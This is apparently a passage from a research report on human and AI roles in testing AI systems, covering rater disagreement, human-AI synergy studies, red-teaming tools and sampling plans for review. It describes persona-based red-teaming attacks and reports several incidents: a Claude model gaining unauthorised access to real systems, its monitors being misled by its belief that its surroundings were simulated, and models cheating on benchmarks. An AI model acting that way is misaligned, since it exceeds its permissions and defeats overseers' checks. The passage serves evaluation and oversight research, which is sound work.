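Wang and colleagues suggest that the higher ratings may have come from someone who knew how journalists use such tools. More generally, they argue that ratings of harm depend on a rater's background and experience, and that more or better raters would not remove the disagreement. They support this with research on labels for offensive language and hate speech. Their own participants also disagreed about what counts as harm. Some thought it was important to consider pupils left behind because they lacked a maths app, while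 others refused to count harms to people who don't use the product.

Researchers also define harms differently. Participants in the AdaTest++ study asked a question-answering bot for the best band, and it named Radiohead. Rastogi and colleagues classify this failure as an allocational harm, in which resources or opportunities go unfairly to one social group, because the bot may presuppose a preference for Western culture. AHA!, a paper from the same year with two of the same authors, limits allocational harms to areas such as jobs, housing, education and healthcare, so a preference for Radiohead would be unlikely to qualify.

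Averaging the labels hides such disagreements. Suppose ten people label an output that contains the slang insult, and only the two who belong to the targeted group call it harmful. A judge that labels such outputs "harmless" would agree perfectly with the majority while missing every use of the insult. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also shows how often the people agreed with each other and, where possible, gives a separate figure for each group that the outputs might hurt.

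There is reason to reserve this decision for people even though they agree so little about what counts as harm. When the standard itself is in dispute, there is no accepted answer against which to measure a model's accuracy. A model does give a single answer, and its maker can publish the instructions behind it, but that answer depends on the model's training and on whoever wrote the instructions. Leaving the decision to the model therefore means accepting a choice that other people have already made, usually without knowing about the product being tested or its users.

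Sometimes the general standard is wrong for the case. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2026), Lee and Kahng give the example of a small online community that wants to allow certain slang as playful banter, though a large technology company's filter would block it. Each standard is reasonable in its own setting. But the community's members have to live with the result, so they have a claim to decide, however accurate the filter is elsewhere.

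A model could still help a community find posts that its members might dispute. Gao and colleagues describe a study in which models judged news summaries from the viewpoints of different people, such as politicians and the general public, before combining the results. A community could use this method on its posts, but it would have to ask real members whether the model had imitated them well. It would also have to choose how much weight to give each viewpoint, which is the decision it wanted help with.

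### Standards that change during grading

The study of EvalGen suggests that people can't write a complete standard in advance for a model to apply. Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen to nine practitioners who build products with language models and asked them to check another model's work. The model had to extract up to three well-known names or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence.

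Five of the nine participants changed their standard as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. They added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which the model had extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs were mixed, both wanted to pass those in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of the two said twice that they had given a bad grade only to be consistent with their earlier grades, even though the output seemed acceptable.

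Participants also interpreted a seemingly clear rule in two ways. They wanted no hashtags in the results, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only looked for the symbol, so it matched the second participant's grades but could never match the first's. The first participant had worked out what the rule should mean only after grading several outputs. When asked whether EvalGen's checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave scores from 1 to 6 out of 7, with an average of 3.8.

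Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this with courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. Their evidence is weaker than the comparison suggests, because participants had at most 40 minutes with a task most had not chosen, and the tweets were unlikely to hurt anyone. A hospital's long-standing policy on medical advice may be more stable, at least until the hospital introduces a product that gives advice in a new way.

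Drift also has good and bad forms. A tester who adds a criterion after seeing an unexpected insult has learned something about the product, but one who relaxes a rule because the product keeps breaking it may have learned that the rule was too strict or may have got used to the failures. The proper-noun example could be either. One way to tell is to show the old and new versions of the rule to someone who hasn't seen the outputs. If that person also prefers the new version, the tester probably didn't change the rule just from getting used to the failures.

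A model judge's instructions contain the standard for harm as it stood when someone wrote them. The model will apply that standard to a million outputs without flagging a case where it makes no sense. This consistency is useful for recognising defined harms, but it is a weakness when the definition is still changing.

The cases that AdaTest++ users marked "Not sure" show where a definition is incomplete. Rastogi and colleagues report that testers of the question-answering bot saved an average of 6.3 such cases each (about 13% of their tests), while testers of the sentiment classifier saved 1.6 (3%). The difference makes sense, since many questions have several acceptable answers but a sentence usually has one sentiment.

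Few of these cases involved harm, but they show that a tester can understand an output completely and still be unable to judge whether it is a failure. One tester told the bot to assume that 2 times 8 makes 18 and 3 times 8 makes 27, and then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic, but the pattern in the question gives 36. Another tester asked for the most popular place for a skiing holiday, and the bot named the Alps, which is much like naming Radiohead as the best band, an answer that counted as a failure. The classifier labelled "She is an illegal immigrant." negative. That may be right, because many people use the phrase with hostility, or it may be a bias against immigrants. Even a more capable judge would not know which answer the company wants, because the company hasn't decided.

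A tester who answers "Not sure" is therefore asking for a rule, and Lee and Kahng have built a system that treats the answer as such a request. A person starts with a short policy, and the system proposes inputs for which the policy is ambiguous. When the product's answer is wrong, the person writes a brief reason. The system then generates similar cases for the person to label, to establish which of them the reason applies to, and uses the labels to revise the product's instructions. It keeps every labelled case in a test set, and a model judge that has seen the person's labels helps compare the product's answers before and after each revision.

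In a controlled study, 16 people wrote more detailed instructions, with explicit limits and examples, and built larger test sets with this system than with a simpler tool. The product's behaviour also came closer to what they intended. The study measured success against each participant's own intentions, so it shows that one person can turn a vague policy into a precise one. If the person writing the community's rules doesn't know the slang insult, the system will help them write a detailed policy that permits it.

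When the standard changes, the old verdicts change too. If a company relaxes a rule in March and its failure rate falls from 8% to 5%, the product may be no safer than in February. To find out, the company has to judge February's outputs again by the new rule. A model can do most of that work in an afternoon if the company kept the outputs and recorded when the rule changed.

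## Whether people test better with model suggestions

Lee and Kahng's participants wrote more detailed instructions with a model's help, and AdaTest's users found several times as many failures as they did with other methods. These studies compared people who had more help with people who had less. A company deciding whether to employ testers at all needs to compare people working with a model to the model working alone, and that comparison can have the opposite result.

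### Better than the person, or better than both

Let *H* be the average score of people working alone, *A* the score of the AI alone, and *T* the average score of people working with the AI. Researchers then distinguish

augmentation = *T* − *H*,

synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *A*),

where max(*H*, *A*) is whichever of the two scores is higher. If the AI is better than the people, the pair can show augmentation without synergy.

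*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a research group that used the same design for several tasks. Participants saw a case and the AI's answer, then gave their own. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Augmentation (the gain over people alone) was 14 points and synergy (the gain over the better of the two alone) was −4, so people would have done better by accepting every AI answer. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73% and the two together scored 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points.

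Augmentation is the useful measure if a law or a company's own rules require a person to approve each result. If the company is free to automate the step, it should look for synergy, because without synergy it could get better results by automating the step and also save the cost of the person.

Synergy is easier to achieve when the result is a list of failures than when it is a verdict on a single output. If a person and a model search separately and pool what they find, the pooled list has at least as many kinds of failure as either list alone. In the earlier shopping assistant example, the better tester found eight kinds and the two together found nine. The comparison is only fair if the two searches together use no more resources than a longer search by the better tester. For a verdict, the pair has to settle on one answer and may choose the worse one.

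### What the two meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy or speed, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, slightly corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.64 means that the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

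Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 analysis covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that does not generate text or images. In October 2026, they repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with an almost entirely new set of experiments.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
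| Results behind that figure | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Results behind that figure | 370 | 171, from 54 experiments |

AI improved people's performance in both analyses, but on average people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 analysis only accepted experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The 2026 analysis dropped that requirement, and fewer than one in ten of its results could be used to compare the pair with the better of the two alone. Experiments that tested the AI alone may also differ in other ways from those that did not.

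The averages are a weak guide to any particular tool, because in both analyses more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Some pairs therefore did much better than the average and others much worse. Testing AI systems also seems to be a small part of both collections. The earlier experiments included classifying images and predicting house prices. The later search started partly from twelve reviews of subjects such as education, medicine and programming, and none of those reviews was about auditing AI.

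Language-model agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, including finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. An agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may still make the same mistakes.

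The result for synergy remained negative after eight experiments with unusual results were left out, though the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. The figure for augmentation may be too high, because smaller experiments showed larger benefits. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results remain unpublished.

### When a pair does better than either alone

In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better to begin with. Synergy averaged 0.46 when people were better and −0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

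Some algebra shows how good they have to be at this. Suppose an AI gives pass-or-fail verdicts and is right with probability *A*. A reviewer overturns its wrong verdicts with probability *k* and its right verdicts with probability *d*. The pair is then right with probability

*T* = *A*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *A*)*k*,

which is higher than *A* only if

*k* / *d* > *A* / (1 − *A*).

To improve on the verdicts of an AI that is right 73% of the time, a reviewer has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely. Such an AI gets 100 of every 1,000 verdicts wrong, so a reviewer who corrects half of those but also overturns 6% of the 900 right ones fixes 50 verdicts and spoils 54.

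Blind trust can't explain all the disappointing results. In the formula, a reviewer who accepts everything has *k* = *d* = 0, so the pair does exactly as well as the AI. To do worse than the AI, as in the hotel experiment, people have to reject good advice too often. Blind trust does the most harm when the person is the better judge, because the pair then does only as well as the AI.

Synergy in the 2024 analysis also varied by type of task, averaging −0.27 for decisions between fixed options and 0.19 for tasks in which people created something. Judging an output is a decision between fixed options, while writing test cases is closer to a creative task. This fits the idea that a model's suggestions are safer while testers are searching than while they are judging outputs. But the figure for creative tasks came from only 34 results, and the true average could be zero.

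The results on division of labour give some support to the third position on automation, that people and models should each take separate steps. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a substantial loss to a large gain. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and more synergy (*p* = 0.031), though more synergy may still mean a smaller loss rather than a gain.

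Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of characteristics they examined. If someone ran independent tests on 12 characteristics that had no effect, the chance of at least one *p*-value of 0.031 or lower would be 1 − 0.969<sup>12</sup>, or about 31%. For a *p*-value of 0.005 or lower, it would be about 6%. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways, such as task difficulty. The result is a good reason to run an experiment on division of labour in testing, but weak evidence of how that experiment would turn out.

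One such experiment, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), resembles the judging step of a test. People and an AI checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its final rating was its most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of judgments that matched that rating. It rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote among those who rated the same sentence.

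The researchers then divided the sentences by the AI's confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is synergy, even though the AI was much more accurate than the people overall. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, which inflates the 89.3% figure somewhat. However, a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

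The people and the AI had judged the sentences separately, which probably helped. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that synergy is well documented when software combines independent judgements. It is much less clear when synergy occurs if people see the AI's answer first. A drawback of dividing cases by confidence is that no person would check the roughly 125 sentences on which the AI was confident but wrong.

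### HAAC's experiment with 71 auditors

HAAC, the workflow that assigns each audit task to an agent, a person or both, gives people suggestions for both attacks and verdicts. Park and colleagues tested it with 71 students from one university course, most of whom had never done red-teaming. Each student looked for failures in a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with HAAC's agents and 12 minutes without them, in the same interface. About half used the agents first, so practice should not favour either condition.

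| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by all auditors | 248 | 310 |
| Attempts that auditors counted as successful | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

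Thirty auditors had a higher success rate with the agents and six had a lower one. The other 35 had no successes in either condition, so about half the group gained nothing by this measure, which the average does not show.

The experiment had no condition in which the agents worked alone, so it can show augmentation but not synergy. The Scenario Generator, which proposes messages, could have sent its own for 12 minutes, with independent judges assessing the replies. It could have sent far more messages than the four or so that an auditor sent in that time, so it might have found more failures even with a lower success rate. The agents would be hard to beat if they were anything like GPT-Red, which far outperformed stored human attacks on prompt injection.

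The evidence for augmentation has a weakness too, because an attack counted as successful if the auditor said so. Auditors working with the agents also saw the verdict of the Detector, the agent that flags possible failures. Suppose the assistant failed in 20% of attempts in both conditions. If auditors noticed a fifth of these failures on their own and 70% with the Detector's help, the reported success rate would rise from 4% to 14% without any improvement in the attacks. Noticing more real failures would still be a benefit, but the Detector may also have persuaded auditors to count harmless replies as failures, and several participants complained that it flagged too much. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies have experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from.

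Individual auditors tried more strategies and products with the agents, though the small rise in types of failure could be chance. But without the agents, the 71 auditors as a group had already covered every attack strategy and every type of failure on the researchers' lists. With the agents, a typical strategy had 21.5 users instead of 10. This wider spread would matter more to a company with three testers, who are more likely to leave some strategies untried. The lists were also fixed in advance, so the counts can't show whether anyone found a kind of failure that the researchers had not thought of.

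### How suggestions steer the search and the verdict

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first number or idea one has seen. It affects the search for attacks, because a tester who reads a suggested attack may write a similar one next. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion or verdict without checking it enough. It matters most when the tester reviews a model's verdict, because accepting it takes one click, while checking it requires rereading the conversation.

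Six of HAAC's auditors described something like anchoring. One said that after using a few suggestions, their own prompts "followed a similar style". Another thought that seeing examples early on might have narrowed their thinking. But twenty-four auditors said the agent had led them to attacks they might not have imagined, while ten thought their own messages were more creative or effective. One auditor said the suggestions gave them a starting point when they had no specific idea but added little when they did.

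Imitation may even have raised the success rate of auditors' own messages. Auditors counted 4.4% of the messages they wrote without the agents as successful, and 12.9% of those they wrote with the agents available. They counted 19.1% of the generated messages as successful, but the difference between 19.1% and 12.9% could easily be chance. Auditors may have learned useful tactics from the suggestions, though the Detector's influence on their verdicts could also explain the rise in their own success rate. If they did learn, a tester can become more effective while also becoming less original, and a success rate would show only the gain in effectiveness.

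The signs of automation bias are less clear than they first appear. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, and auditors recorded the same type of failure for 264 of these. But they counted only 51 attempts as successful, so at least 224 of the flagged attempts were not among the successes. Auditors may have left the suggested type in place even when they thought the attack had not worked.

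The severity ratings are just as puzzling. With the agents, auditors rated 133 attempts high or critical, at least 82 of which they did not count as successful. Without the agents, they gave 35 such ratings and counted only 11 successes. Some auditors may therefore have rated the harm an attack was meant to cause, whether or not it succeeded.

The reports are stronger evidence, because auditors submitted nearly all the drafts unchanged. One auditor said they felt less connected to those reports than to ones they had written themselves. Longer reports therefore don't show that auditors were more careful. Someone who reads the records later also can't tell whether an auditor considered a label or just left it in place.

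### PersonaTeaming and the value of editing

HAAC's auditors could send a suggested message with little thought. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studied people who put more work into the suggestions. In its tool, a red-teamer describes a persona, and a model rewrites harmful requests from that persona's point of view. The red-teamer can then edit the results or ask for more ideas.

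Eleven people who evaluate AI systems for a living tried the tool. They first spent about 10 minutes changing prompts by hand, then 10 minutes with a tool that offered fixed lists of risks and attack styles, and finally 30 minutes with personas. Everyone followed the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the last session. The researchers tested an automatic version of the method separately, but the study had no session in which the model attacked alone, so, like HAAC, it can't show synergy.

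Participants who edited the model's prompts more often had more successful attacks (correlation 0.79, confidence interval 0.35 to 0.94). Those who wrote more personas had fewer successes (correlation −0.68). One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote more personas than anyone else but made only three edits and had no successes.

Deng and colleagues conclude that editing the model's prompts further seems more productive than writing more personas. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't show that the edits were good. If every edit had the same 30% chance of success, nine edits would produce 2.7 successes on average and three would produce 0.9, so people who edited more would have more successes even without any special skill. The two correlations are also linked, because all participants took between 15 and 21 actions, so anyone who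 spent many of them on personas had fewer left for edits. With 11 people, a single wrong count could change the result noticeably, and the paper is inconsistent about one participant, who has no successes in one passage and a successful attack in another.

The participants' comments show more clearly what the person and the model each contributed. All 11 were surprised by prompts the model derived from their own personas. One participant described a product designer, and the model wrote a prompt in which a designer, annoyed at the time spent on accessibility, asks for a speech dismissing the needs of disabled users. The prompt worked. Several participants used suggestions to get unstuck without following them. One read a suggestion about the character's technical skill and instead thought of a researcher under pressure to finish some work, which became a successful attack.

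Personas also affected how willing participants were to make a request harmful. Those who wrote about themselves were more reluctant, while writing about an invented character made the request feel less personal. A suggestion can therefore help a tester who knows what to try but does not want to write it.

One participant noticed that most of the model's prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. This is one person's opinion, but the problem would not show up in a success rate. If a model writes as a caricature of an elderly immigrant, the test shows how the system treats the caricature, and real elderly immigrants may phrase their requests quite differently. The tester who edits the prompt needs to know the group well enough to recognize the caricature.

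### CriticGPT: the same bugs with fewer false alarms

Neither HAAC nor PersonaTeaming compared a person working with a model to the model alone, but OpenAI had already made that comparison for code review in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to mark passages of code and comment on their faults. To create difficult cases with known answers, they paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written.

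Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Working alone, they caught far fewer of the hidden bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from a review containing its comments. They often kept or deleted these comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent bugs.

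Whether this is synergy depends on what one measures. Jain and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which the pair could not exceed the AI's own performance, which is a fair reading if the aim is to catch bugs. McAleese and colleagues look at false alarms as well. They could make CriticGPT more or less talkative by choosing, from many drafts, the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + *m* × number of marked passages.

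Raising CriticGPT's *m* setting produces longer reviews, which catch more bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. The researchers report that no value of *m* would have let CriticGPT alone match a person working with it on both thoroughness and false alarms.

So the person mainly helped by removing bad comments, much as AdaTest's users filtered out invalid tests. A better model would leave less to remove in both cases. Missed bugs would still be a problem, because a reviewer who starts from a finished list has little reason to look for bugs that aren't on it.

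### Which remedies researchers have tested

One remedy for automation bias is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this kind of forced thinking reduced over-reliance. An auditor could record a verdict on the conversation before seeing the Detector's flags. This takes longer, and some auditors may then defend their first answer against a good objection. The company can also calculate *H*, *A* and *T* for its own auditors if it keeps each auditor's first verdict, the Detector's verdict and the auditor's final verdict, and has experts judge a sample of the conversations. Testers could similarly reduce anchoring in their search by writing down a few attacks of their own before they open the list of suggestions, though neither HAAC nor PersonaTeaming tried this.

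Another remedy is to show people the evidence and leave out the conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of AI help on different groups of people, using sentences the AI was unsure about. When people saw the AI's rating, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and selected quotations, their answers improved where the AI was right and did not get worse where it was wrong. With people using this version for the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This supports Tim Miller's proposal to offer evidence instead of recommendations.

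People may also need to find out when the AI is wrong. Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Synergy averaged −0.31 where participants saw the AI's explanations but never the right answers, and 0.3 where they saw both, though the second figure comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues therefore think the 2024 analysis makes collaboration look worse than it could be. However, no study varied the feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

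Feedback is hard to provide in an audit because auditors seldom learn whether a reply they approved later hurt someone. A company could mix in conversations that experts have already judged and show auditors the experts' verdicts afterwards. This would teach auditors when to distrust the Detector, if those verdicts are sound and the added conversations resemble the real ones.

All of these arrangements need continued checking, even once they work. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people checking facts got better with practice. As they improved, the evidence that had helped them at first stopped helping, and the versions that steered them more strongly began to lower their accuracy. An agent that improves a beginner's audits in the first week may therefore hold back the same auditor months later.

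## How much human review is enough

Reviewers need time to record a verdict before seeing the model's, weigh evidence and judge practice cases, and a company can pay for only a limited number of hours. Suppose a person needs two minutes to read an output and decide whether it is harmful. Reading all 10,000 outputs from the earlier example would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Reading only the 585 that the model judge flagged would take 19.5 hours.

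The second plan cuts review time by 94%, but nobody would read the 9,415 outputs that the judge cleared, which include 10 of the 100 harmful ones. The company also wouldn't know that the number was 10, because a judge that missed 1,000 harmful outputs could have produced the same flags.

Two minutes per flag is optimistic for anything longer than a chatbot's answer. In OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment, contractors spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. At that pace, reviewing 585 flags would take about 488 hours.

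How much to read depends on the goal. A company that wants to repair every harm the judge caught has to read all the flags. If it only wants to know what share of the flags are correct, it can read a random 200 in under seven hours and estimate that share to within about four percentage points. Either way, it learns nothing about the outputs the judge cleared.

### Reading only what the software flags

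Large testing programmes already depend on flags. When NIST, the US standards institute, looked for models that had cheated in its tests, it considered it infeasible to read every transcript by hand. It instead gave language models a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark and had them score the transcripts. Such a list speeds up the search, but it mostly directs reviewers to kinds of cheating that somebody has already described.

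A search can also miss whole groups of transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for tests in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Anthropic staff assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, later noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, which would have taken a person about 150 working years at two minutes each. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

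A model can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the most serious of the four incidents, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this.

People can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about some of the company's training tasks as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use too long. In the example of the 585 flags, 85% are false alarms, so reviewers can get into the habit of dismissing flags.

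### What a clean sample proves

The company can check the judge by also reading a random sample of the outputs it cleared. A sample of 300 takes ten hours and brings the total to 29.5. If a share *r* of the cleared outputs is harmful, the chance that *n* random checks find no harm is about

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *n* = 300, this chance is 5% when *r* is about 1%. A reader who finds no harm in 300 outputs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of the cleared outputs are harmful. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks, or 100 hours.

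A limit of 1% still allows about 94 harmful outputs among the 9,415 that the judge cleared, more than the 90 it caught. The sample is also unlikely to include any of the ten harmful outputs that the judge missed. Each has a 3.2% chance of being among the 300, so the chance of including at least one is about 1 − 0.968<sup>10</sup>, or 28%. Raising that to 95% would mean reading about 2,440 cleared outputs, which would take 81 hours.

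Random checks are much better at detecting a large failure. In the earlier example, the judge cleared 95 outputs containing a slang insult that the company's labellers didn't recognise. A sample of 300 would include at least one of these about 95% of the time. But the reviewer has to know the insult, so someone in the targeted group could find more in ten hours than someone outside it could in 81.

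The calculation also assumes that readers notice every harm. If a tired reader notices only half, 300 clean verdicts support a limit of about 2% instead of 1%.

### Random, risk-based and stratified checks

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) addresses a similar budgeting problem. AI now writes most of the new code at leading AI developers, and the paper proposes that independent auditors check whether the people responsible still understand it. In a comprehension audit, the auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a model's training, and call a meeting at short notice. The people responsible must explain, without using AI to form their answers, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. If they can't, any release that depends on the work must wait until they fix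 the problem.

Auditors can hold only a limited number of these meetings. The table shows how many randomly chosen audits they need for a given chance of finding at least one failure.

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

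The figures come from the same formula as the sample of cleared outputs. Seventeen audits are enough to detect that people poorly understand a quarter of the work, and Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect problems this widespread. For rarer failures, they say auditors need other clues, such as a team suddenly producing more work or spending less time reviewing it. In model testing, useful clues might include a judge's score just below the cut-off, a disagreement between two judges, or a subject the test generator refused to write tests for.

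Using such clues to choose which outputs to check is called *risk-based* sampling. *Stratified* sampling divides the outputs into groups and checks some from each. To compare the two, suppose that 1,000 of the 9,415 cleared outputs concern medicines or money, and that the company suspects most of the missed harms are among them. It can check 300 outputs. The table gives its chance of finding at least one of the ten missed harms, first if eight of them are in the suspected group and then if none are.

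| How the company chooses 300 outputs | Eight of ten harms in the suspected group | No harms in the suspected group |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all cleared outputs | 28% | 28% |
| All from the suspected group | 94% | 0% |
| 200 from the suspected group, 100 from the rest | 84% | 11% |

Risk-based sampling works best if reviewers are right about where the errors are, and fails completely if they are wrong. A stratified sample finds slightly fewer of the errors they suspect but keeps some chance of finding ones they don't. A company whose suspicions are well tested should put most of its checks where it suspects errors, while a company testing a new product has less reason to trust its suspicions.

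When a sample is stratified, missed harms have to be estimated separately for each group and then added up. If reviewers check 200 of the 1,000 outputs in the suspected group and find two harms, then check 100 of the remaining outputs and find none, the best estimate is about ten missed harms in total. Pooling the checks and applying a rate of two in 300 to all 9,415 outputs would wrongly give about 63.

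Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some work at random or spread audits across teams, and to report these results separately from those of audits prompted by suspicion. Otherwise, a rise in failures might only mean that the auditors had become better at guessing where to look.

### Whether reviewers are still paying attention

The number of outputs someone has reviewed doesn't show how carefully they read them. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Among changes with no detected AI use, excluding those from accounts that submit changes in bulk, a second person had formally reviewed about 80%, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate. For changes with traces of AI use, it had fallen to 36%.

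Fewer comments may mean that reviewers paid less attention, but they may have had less to criticise or left routine remarks to software. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code, so even the same number of comments would have been spread over many more lines. A company that tracked only the share of changes with a review would have missed almost all of this.

Testing teams could adopt comprehension audits, in which someone picks a few verdicts each month and asks the reviewer to explain, without the model's help, why the output passed or failed. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so even occasional questions might make reviewers more careful. But nobody has yet piloted comprehension audits at an AI company, and a reviewer who can explain the sampled verdicts may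 still have rushed the others.

### What the reading does to the reader

Review can also distress the people who do it, which a count of hours doesn't measure. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that distress among red-teamers is a workplace safety problem. They describe red-teamers who reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They also cite a survey of 188 content moderators, who do similar reading. Lasting distress was higher among the moderators who saw distressing material more often.

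Red-teamers also have to play a role. For example, a tester may adopt the coded language of white supremacists to find out whether a model will produce racist material. Pendse and colleagues think this active role adds a risk that moderators don't face. Their evidence includes a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still measurable when they communicated with the learner only by text, which is closer to what red-teamers do.

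Researchers don't know how common such distress is among red-teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes the lack of empirical research on the subject. Pendse and colleagues rely largely on interviews, press accounts and comparisons with other jobs, and they acknowledge that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their work. The effect probably depends on what people test and for how long. Spending an afternoon looking for invented discounts is very different from spending months testing for content about child abuse.

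A test generator can do the role-playing, but people still have to read the replies. At two minutes per output, someone who reads all 10,000 sees a harmful one about every three hours. Someone who reads only the outputs the judge flags sees between four and five an hour. If the judge cleared 99% of the harmless outputs instead of 95%, that reader would see about 14 an hour. A more accurate judge therefore shortens the work but exposes the reader to more harmful outputs per hour.

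Adding a random sample of cleared outputs has the side benefit of slightly lowering the share of harmful material that reviewers read. A company can also limit how many harmful outputs one person reads in a day, not just the hours. OpenAI's guidance on outside red-teamers, which Pendse and colleagues cite, calls for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. These belong in the budget too, because if a cheaper plan wears out the best reviewers, the company will lose the people who recognise harms that others miss.

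### Which tests need approval before they run

Reviewing a sample of transcripts after the test is reasonable when the system under test can only produce text that nobody outside the test will see. If the system can send messages, spend money, change records or reach the internet, it may do damage before anyone reads the transcript.

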